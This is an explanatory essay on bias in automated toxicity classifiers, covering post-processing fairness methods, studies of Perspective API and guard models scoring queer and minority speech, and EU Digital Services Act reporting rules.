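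Take the invented classifier from the opening section. It catches 80% of toxic comments in both sets, but it flags 5% of harmless background comments and 20% of harmless comments that mention Muslims. One might expect the method to bring the 20% down. But releasing flagged comments at random lowers both rates in the same proportion, so getting from 20% to 5% would also cut the share of toxic comments caught from 80% to 20%. The realistic options are these:

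| Decisions | False positive rate, background | False positive rate, Muslims | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 5% | 20% | 80% | 73 | 32 |
| Flag nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 160 |
| Worsen the background | 20% | 20% | 80% | 208 | 32 |

If both kinds of error count equally, the linear program's solution is to flag nothing, which makes 160 errors instead of 240. If missing a toxic comment is between 2 and 26 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the solution is the last row, with p = 0.96 and q = 0.16 for background comments. Comments about Muslims are treated as before, so the people who write them are no better off, and the site now flags 180 harmless background comments instead of 45.

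Random flipping can also give similar comments different outcomes. A friendly remark about football has the same 16% chance of removal as a borderline insult that the classifier only just passed. Someone who posts the same flagged background comment 20 times has a 56% chance of getting it through at least once. A site could prevent this by deriving the random draw from the comment's text, but then changing a comma would produce a new draw.

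### Equality by making things worse

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call such results "levelling down". They object to making one group worse off without helping the other, and blame the habit of measuring fairness only as a gap between groups. They propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead. For instance, a site might aim to flag no more than 10% of harmless comments about any group. In the example, only the decisions on comments about Muslims would then have to change. The site might have to miss more abuse of Muslims to reach 10%, but it would not have to make its decisions on the background worse to equalize the groups.

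Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in letting the worst-served group set the standard: the organisation making the decisions is then harmed by its poor predictions about that group, so it has a reason to improve them. This argument makes sense for a lender, which loses money whenever it turns away a good customer. It is less convincing for a website that buys its scores, because the site can't improve the classifier and the 135 additional mistakes mainly harm the people whose comments disappear.

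### A separate threshold for each group

Much of the accuracy loss in the example comes from working with yes-or-no decisions. The scores contain more information, and Hardt and colleagues also show how to use it. For the eight invented comments, a threshold of 0.65 for the subgroup and 0.4 for the background classifies every comment correctly, so it achieves equalized odds without losing accuracy.

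This works so well because the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments perfectly within each set. If it separates them less well in one group, there may be no useful pair of thresholds that equalises both error rates. The site can then equalise them by using two thresholds for a group, flagging every comment that scores above the upper one, none that score below the lower one, and a random selection of those in between. Even then, the classifier can't do better on any group than it does on the worst-served one.

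A site can equalize only the false positive rates without using randomness, by picking for each group the threshold at which it flags, for example, 5% of harmless comments. This threshold will be higher for a group that the classifier over-flags than for the background, so the site will miss more abuse of that group.

Adjusting scores after training can work nearly as well as building fairness in from the start if the scores are good. Let d be the largest difference, over all groups, labels and thresholds, between the share of comments above the threshold under the actual scores and the share under ideal scores. Hardt and colleagues prove that the adjusted classifier's expected loss exceeds that of the best classifier satisfying equalized odds by at most 2√2 × d. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and d is 0.02, the excess loss is less than 0.06 per comment.

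### The Fair Score Transformer

Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*, reshape the scores themselves. Their Fair Score Transformer looks for new scores r′ that stay as close as possible to the original scores r, while keeping the disparity within a chosen limit ε:

| average r′ for group a and label y − average r′ for label y | ≤ ε, for every group a and for y = 0 and y = 1.

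This is equalized odds applied to average scores instead of decisions. The best new score has an exact formula:

r′ = [1 + μ − √((1 + μ)² − 4rμ)] / (2μ), or r′ = r if μ = 0.

A positive μ lowers the score and a negative μ raises it. With μ = 1, the formula reduces to 1 − √(1 − r). Jigsaw's naively trained model gave the sentence about a gay and lesbian film festival a score of 0.82. The adjustment would lower that to 0.58, and a site with a threshold of 0.8 would publish the sentence. A score of 0.97 would fall only to 0.83. Comments with the same μ keep their relative order.

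The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how likely each comment is to be toxic and, if this isn't known, which groups it mentions.
2. Use a set of comments to find two weights for each group, one for toxic and one for harmless comments, that meet the limit with the least change to the scores.
3. Calculate μ for each new comment from these weights and the estimated probabilities, and transform its score.
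4. Choose a threshold for the new scores.

If harmless comments about Muslims score too high on average, the weight for harmless comments makes μ positive for comments about Muslims, especially those that look harmless, and slightly negative for other comments.

Groups with equal average scores can still receive different decisions, because one group's scores can be more spread out than another's. Baldini and colleagues therefore tried many combinations of ε and threshold, and kept those that no other combination beat on both accuracy and equalized odds. Wei and colleagues had tested the method on tabular data on income, credit, reoffending and medical spending. Fine-tuned language models produce a different distribution of scores, with most close to 0 or 1, but recalibrating the scores before adjusting them made little difference.

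### Results for BERT

The table gives the equalized-odds gap for BERT on Civil Comments before and after Baldini and colleagues applied the Fair Score Transformer.

| Comments mentioning | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any religion | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Christians | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Jews | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Muslims | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Any race | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| White people | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Black people | 0.13 | 0.11 |
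| Gender or sexual orientation | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Women | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Men | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| LGBT people | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Baldini and colleagues fitted the method to the three broad categories only. The gap for gender and sexual orientation halved, but the gap for LGBT people did not change and was then the largest in the table. They note that the unchanged subgroups are mostly the smallest, and conclude that the method does not overly favour any subgroup. But this is a poor result for a site worried about wrongly flagging harmless comments by or about gay people, because the adjustment helps comments about men and women but not these. Fitting the method to LGBT comments separately might help if enough of them are labelled.

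Halving the gap for religion lowered accuracy by 2%, and in some cases the loss was close to zero. Hardt and colleagues' method, which randomly flips some predictions, also reduced the gaps, but it produces only one result, so a developer can't choose a slightly larger gap to get better accuracy.

Both methods did worse on HateXplain. Random flipping lowered balanced accuracy by more than six percentage points in some cases. The Fair Score Transformer achieved smaller reductions in disparity, some of which disappeared on the test posts. A shortage of data may be the reason. Only 481 posts in the development set mention religion, and Baldini and colleagues had to split that set between fitting the method and choosing its settings.

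### Knowing which groups a comment mentions

A threshold for comments about Muslims is no use unless the software recognises such comments as they arrive. Hardt and colleagues' method assumes that the group is known. The Fair Score Transformer can work with estimated group probabilities, but then its success depends on a second classifier, which can have disparities of its own. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, study whether software recognises posts about different groups equally well. If it often fails to recognise comments about one group, the correction will often not be applied to them. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) proves a limit on how much an inaccurate group predictor can worsen the results, and this limit grows with the predictor's errors.

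Comments also often mention several groups. Five religions can occur in 32 combinations, including none, and setting a separate threshold for each combination would require far more labelled comments than most datasets have. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that for several fairness conditions, the best rule needs only one adjustable number per group, even when groups overlap, so five numbers would be enough for the five religions.

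All of this concerns the groups that a comment mentions. To correct the scores of harmless posts in African-American English, a website would have to recognise the dialect or guess the author's race, and many users would probably object to a website guessing their race.

Meta adjusts scores in hundreds of its production models to calibrate predictions within subgroups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which does not require developers to list the subgroups. Calibration within groups generally conflicts with equalized odds, as Hardt and colleagues point out, so a platform that achieves one should not expect to achieve the other.

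### Correcting a closed language model

In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues (2024) avoid having to identify groups during scoring. They prompted Google's PaLM 2 to judge Civil Comments. Its false positive rate was 1.89 times as high for comments mentioning Muslims, and 1.48 times as high for comments mentioning Jews, as for comments mentioning Christians. Asking the model to be "as fair as possible" still left the rates for Muslims and Jews about 40% higher than the rate for Christians.

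They then trained a small second model whose output is added to the language model's logit:

final logit = language model's logit + correction.

Its training penalises both differences between the scores of harmless comments about different groups and large departures from the original scores. Only the training comments need group labels. The correction narrowed the gap without much loss of AUC. It also helped when Atwood and colleagues moved it to a larger version of PaLM 2, though accuracy fell more. When they could train a classifier on the model's embeddings, adding the fairness penalty to that training generally worked better than correcting the scores afterwards.

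For Civil Comments, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, ask the language model whether a comment is toxic and also, in five separate prompts, whether it mentions each of five religions. A small classifier, trained with a fairness condition, turns the answers into a decision. Leaving out the answers about religion did not worsen results on this dataset, although it usually did on the others. This may be partly because their measure of disparity weights each combination of religions by its share of all comments, so large errors on comments about a rarely mentioned religion hardly affect it.

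*Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) changes the instructions instead of the scores, giving an unaltered model a playbook of decision rules learned from examples. On HateXplain, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labeled 41% of non-hateful posts about eight groups as hate speech without the playbook and 17% with it. For posts that mention gay people, the share fell from 31% to zero. F1 rose from 72.0 to 77.4, so the improvement didn't come simply from flagging fewer posts. The same playbook also helped Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which suggests that the rules aren't specific to one model. However, the false positive rates are based on only 137 posts, and those for single groups on a few dozen at most.

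### Thresholds for each community

*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that Reddit communities differ in how much they tolerate different kinds of personal attack, and recommended calibrating moderation for each community. Moderators who tried the tool in *Needling Through the Threads* (2025) repeatedly adjusted its toxicity threshold until it suited the way their members talk.

Past moderation decisions are a risky guide for adjusting scores and thresholds. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, comments blaming moderators had often been removed, so classifiers trained on those decisions could learn to flag even neutral mentions of moderators, the same error as treating the word "gay" as toxic.

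A community that sets its own threshold also affects how large the disparities between groups are, probably without knowing it. For example, if the classifier gives harmless comments about gay people higher scores than other harmless comments, a community that lowers its threshold to catch more abuse will wrongly remove those comments among the first.

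## What biased scores do once they are in use

The harm done by a wrong toxicity score depends on what a website does with it. Perspective API is the best example for comparing uses, because newspapers, gaming platforms, forums and researchers all relied on its scores.

### Newspapers, games and forums

Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day. The New York Times used the scores in its Moderator tool, which sorted comments for its human moderators and approved those most likely to pass a manual review. A harmless comment with an inflated score would miss the quick approval and have to wait. On FACEIT, a European gaming platform, a high score could lead to a warning or a ban, though players could appeal to a human moderator. Cofina, a Portuguese media company, used Perspective on its sports and financial newspapers and reported needing 60% less human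 moderation.

Smaller sites used it too. A plugin for the forum software Discourse showed a message to anyone who tried to submit a post with a high score, and alerted the moderators. The plugin could also score old posts and, if the forum's owner chose, posts in private sections.

These uses had benefits. After adopting Perspective, The New York Times opened about a third more articles to comments, which gave everyone more places to speak, including people whose comments Perspective tended to score too high.

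### Measured effects on commenters

The best evidence that scores change what people write comes from warnings shown before posting. In a controlled study with the newspaper company McClatchy, 40% of users changed their comment in response to the feedback. OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for publishers, studied commenters who edited their language. Of these, 44.7% replaced or removed offensive words and 7.6% rewrote the whole comment. Some of the other 48% may have disguised the offensive word. Kiritchenko and colleagues recount that in 2018, adding a friendly word such as "love" to an offensive post was enough to make Perspective misclassify it.

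Jigsaw's announcement doesn't break any of these results down by group. Suppose a site shows warnings on 5% of harmless background comments and 20% of harmless comments that mention Muslims, the rates of the invented classifier in the opening section. If 40% of the commenters who are warned reword their comments, they change 2% of the harmless background comments and 8% of the harmless comments that mention Muslims. A gay man who deletes the word "gay" to clear a warning would count among the 40% who responded to the feedback.

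Evidence about deleted posts is closer to what critics worry about, but harder to attribute to a classifier. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, cite research in which platforms removed a disproportionate amount of content by transgender people, often after mislabelling it as "adult" or "toxic". Black activists have also reported that Facebook removed their posts about racism. User complaints, human moderators and other software can all lead to deletions, so a group's high removal rate does not show how much toxicity scores contributed. A platform could find out by ignoring the score for a random sample of posts and comparing the outcomes with those for other posts.

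### Drag queens and white nationalists

The best-known study of Perspective and queer speech measured toxicity scores, not deletions. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers also read the tweets and found conventionally offensive words that meant something different among LGBTQ people. They connected this with "mock impoliteness", the friendly insults LGBTQ people use to prepare one another for hostility from outsiders.

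The comparison depends on the white nationalists' style as much as on the drag queens'. Someone can argue for racial separation without swearing, and the 2024 audit of commercial services found that Perspective often missed hatred in polite language. The same ranking can therefore result from scoring the drag queens too high or the white nationalists too low. A site that deleted tweets based on these scores would have silenced some of the drag queens, but the study doesn't show that Twitter did so.

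Dorn and colleagues studied reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use among themselves without contempt. They turned tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 templates and inserted eight different slurs. Six transgender or non-binary annotators then judged whether each sentence was harmful, first assuming that its author belonged to the insulted group and then assuming that the author did not. They called 15.5% of the sentences harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second. Part of this gap comes from the instructions, which said that only outsiders could commit most kinds of harm, such as using a slur pejoratively. Even so, a service that receives only the text must give a sentence the same score whoever wrote it.

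In 464 of the sentences, the wording showed that the author belonged to the group. Dorn and colleagues report very low precision on these, 0.08 for Perspective, meaning that 92% of the sentences it flagged were harmless. Such low precision makes the classifiers look worse than they are, because so few of the 464 were harmful. The published shares of harmful sentences caught are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so probably 15 of the sentences were harmful. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from that number.

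| Classifier | Harmful sentences caught | Harmless sentences flagged (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perspective | 7 of 15 | about 19% |
| Mistral | 11 of 15 | about 27% |
| Detoxify | 9 of 15 | about 45% |
| Llama 2 | 13 of 15 | about 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14 of 15 | about 56% |
| Llama 2, told the author's identity and given examples | 11 of 15 | about 15% |

Detoxify is a free toxicity classifier, and the comparison is unfair to it because Dorn and colleagues chose the original tweets from those it had scored as highly toxic. The last row is more encouraging than the paper's summary. Giving Llama 2 four worked examples and a statement about the author cut its false positive rate by about two-thirds, though the model also missed two more harmful sentences. However, a moderation system would rarely know the author's identity, and anyone could claim to belong to the group.

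A classifier that cannot tell quoting a word from using it may also flag replies that object to a slur, because they often quote it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) argues for teaching models this distinction, but warns that a rule protecting such replies would also protect abuse written as a reply. People can use counterspeech to harass their political opponents, too.

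Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, removed the toxic tweets from a collection of 5 million American political tweets and used embeddings to measure how far its content shifted. It shifted noticeably, whichever toxicity metric and embedding model they used. Even a perfect classifier would change the content if some subjects attracted more abuse than others, so the shift isn't by itself evidence of unintended bias, but it does mean that a site can make a subject less visible without deciding to.

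### Filtering and grading language models

Toxicity scores also affect people who never post on a site that uses them, because developers use the scores to build language models. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues counted for *Bye Bye Perspective API*, 140 relied on Perspective's scores as a measuring instrument, with 50 using them to measure online discussion, 61 to evaluate language models and 29 to filter the models' training text. Another 83 compared Perspective with other classifiers, and the remaining 18 were critiques.

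To filter training data, a developer scores a large collection of text with a classifier, removes what it flags and trains the language model on the rest. Google and DeepMind have reported doing this with Perspective, and Cohere has described a related method. Hartmann and colleagues cite *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and others, 2021) as an example.

If the classifier over-flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs and text about LGBTQ people, the filter removes harmless text of these kinds more often than other harmless text. Hartmann and colleagues expect the resulting models to be worse at understanding the affected communities and at writing as they do, citing *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021).

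The size of the loss depends on the error rates. If 1% of the harmless sentences in a collection mention gay people, and a filter wrongly drops 20% of those and 5% of the rest, the share that mentions gay people falls from 1% to 0.84%. Training data would still include plenty of sentences about gay people, but the filter would remove slang, jokes and blunt personal stories more often than encyclopedia articles.

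*SLAyiNG*, the collection of harmless queer slang, tests a classifier used in one such filter. The classifier, which flagged 7.81% of the collection's examples, was trained on data from Jigsaw's comments and is part of the filtering for Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models. *SLAyiNG* also reports that this classifier gave gay men's slang the highest toxicity scores, while a second classifier gave the highest scores to bisexual women's slang. Two developers using different filters could therefore remove different communities' language.

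After training, many developers used Perspective again to score the finished model's answers. This can favor a model that avoids a subject. Suppose two models are equally polite, but one mentions gay people in 10% of its answers and the other in 1%. If Perspective flags 20% of polite answers that mention gay people and 5% of the others, it will flag 6.5% of the first model's answers and about 5.2% of the second's. A developer who chooses the model with fewer flagged answers will then choose the one that rarely mentions gay people.

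Researchers have used Perspective's scores as training labels for other classifiers and then graded those classifiers against Perspective as well. A classifier that had copied Perspective's mistakes would do well on such a test. Hartmann and colleagues describe this circular use of scores in detail but don't measure its effect. They say their evidence for it is qualitative, together with the survey. It is unknown how much of any finished model's behaviour comes from the filter.

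### Results that nobody can repeat

Perspective was free, returned scores within a tenth of a second and came from a Google company, which helps explain why so many researchers adopted it. Some then used it for purposes it didn't suit. When it was used to detect incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 against human labels was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so abuse at the end of a long comment would not have affected the score. This limit was missing from its published documentation.

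Results also became hard to compare over time because Jigsaw retrained the model. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Their rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a public toxicity ranking, so a company could have risen without changing its model. The new version may have stopped flagging harmless mentions of groups, or it may have missed more abuse, and the totals don't show which.

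Outsiders could measure a disparity in Perspective but couldn't trace its cause. For example, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. With African-American English, the raters might have misread the dialect, they might have had misleading instructions, or the comments they received might have contained too few harmless examples. Depending on the cause, the remedy would be other raters, better instructions or more text. Without records of the raters and the labelling, nobody outside the company could tell which to recommend.

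To preserve what they could, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets, and some of the posts may no longer be available. Anyone who has the texts can recompute a false positive rate or an AUC for a subgroup. Counterfactual tests need scores for newly written sentences, so once the service closes, researchers will be able to use only pairs that someone has already scored.

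Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published datasets, model descriptions and its own findings of bias, and ran a public competition to reduce that bias. Much of the criticism was possible only because of this openness, and companies that publish less attract fewer studies of their faults.

### What replaces it

Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access to Perspective in February 2026 and will keep the service running until 31 December. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and less demand for a standalone tool. It offers no direct help with moving to another service, though it mentions various tools inspired by Perspective.

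Many sites will probably turn to general language models. On the Discourse support forum, users of the plugin were advised to use the software's AI and automation features instead. One forum owner had found Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate and had no toxicity tool other than Perspective. Another user suggested a newer version of Gemini.

The main specialised alternatives are Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation service and guard models. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared the written policies of OpenAI's service and three guard models. The table also includes what Hartmann and colleagues report about Detoxify.

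| Tool | How it defines what to flag | What its documentation tells users about groups |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Labels from three Jigsaw competitions | Warns of bias "towards already vulnerable minority groups" |
| OpenAI moderation | Thirteen fixed categories | Defines hate as expressing, inciting or promoting hatred based on race, religion, sexual orientation and other traits |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Fourteen categories from an industry and academic body | Forbids text that demeans or dehumanises people for personal characteristics |
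| ShieldGemma (Google) | A policy written into the prompt | Forbids racial slurs, permits positive references to protected groups |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | Thirteen types of harm | Has a category for toxic language and hate speech but does not define it |

Only Detoxify's developers admit a fault in their entry. They add that the model scores swear words as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", which fairly describes what happened to the drag queens. The other entries are rules. "I am a gay man" breaks none of them, but a good rule doesn't guarantee that the model's scores will match it.

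Chance and Chang tested classifiers on 300 posts containing slurs for Black people, gay men or women. Members of the groups concerned had judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses, and WildGuard flagged all of these. WildGuard was built to screen requests to chatbots, so ordinary posts are an unusual input, but a site that used it as a comment filter would get this result. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed slurs for Black people and gay men at high rates, even though using a word with pride does not demean anyone.

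The systems agreed little with the human judgements overall, and least on the slur against Black people, where agreement was usually worse than chance. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the annotators assumed that the post's author belonged to the group, while Llama Guard and WildGuard received only the post. Chance and Chang also report written explanations from OpenAI's moderation service, which is odd for a service that returns category scores, so its results in that part of the study need checking.

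ShieldGemma's policy can be changed without retraining the model. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is allowed, the average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Because scores fell for both kinds of post, the model had mostly become more lenient, and a site using the new policy would miss more real abuse.

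The replacements don't solve the problem of silent changes either. OpenAI can replace its moderation model with a new version without changing the model's name. A site can keep a fixed copy of Detoxify or an open guard model, but a guard model's definition of hate depends on whoever writes the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues recommend publishing those prompts and recording every change.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

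The public has sometimes learned about moderation errors through leaks. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, recall that documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen included an error figure for Meta's terrorism detectors. Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act now requires online services that moderate content, except small companies, to report at least once a year on their automated tools, including indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error. Article 42 requires the largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report every six months and to break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

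Neither article requires a breakdown by the group a post mentions or the group its author belongs to. A single error rate can hide a large disparity. If 2% of a platform's harmless posts mention Muslims, and its classifier wrongly flags 20% of those and 5% of the rest, the platform would report an overall false positive rate of 5.3%. The breakdown by language would show that a classifier works badly in Hungarian, but not that it works badly in African-American English, which would count as English.

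The largest platforms must also assess the risks that their services pose to freedom of expression and non-discrimination, taking their moderation systems into account, and publish reports on these assessments. The Act doesn't require those reports to include error rates by group. A platform could use a sample of labelled posts to calculate error rates for each group mentioned, without knowing anything about who wrote them. To calculate error rates by the writer's group, it would have to record or guess people's race, religion or sexuality, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such information.
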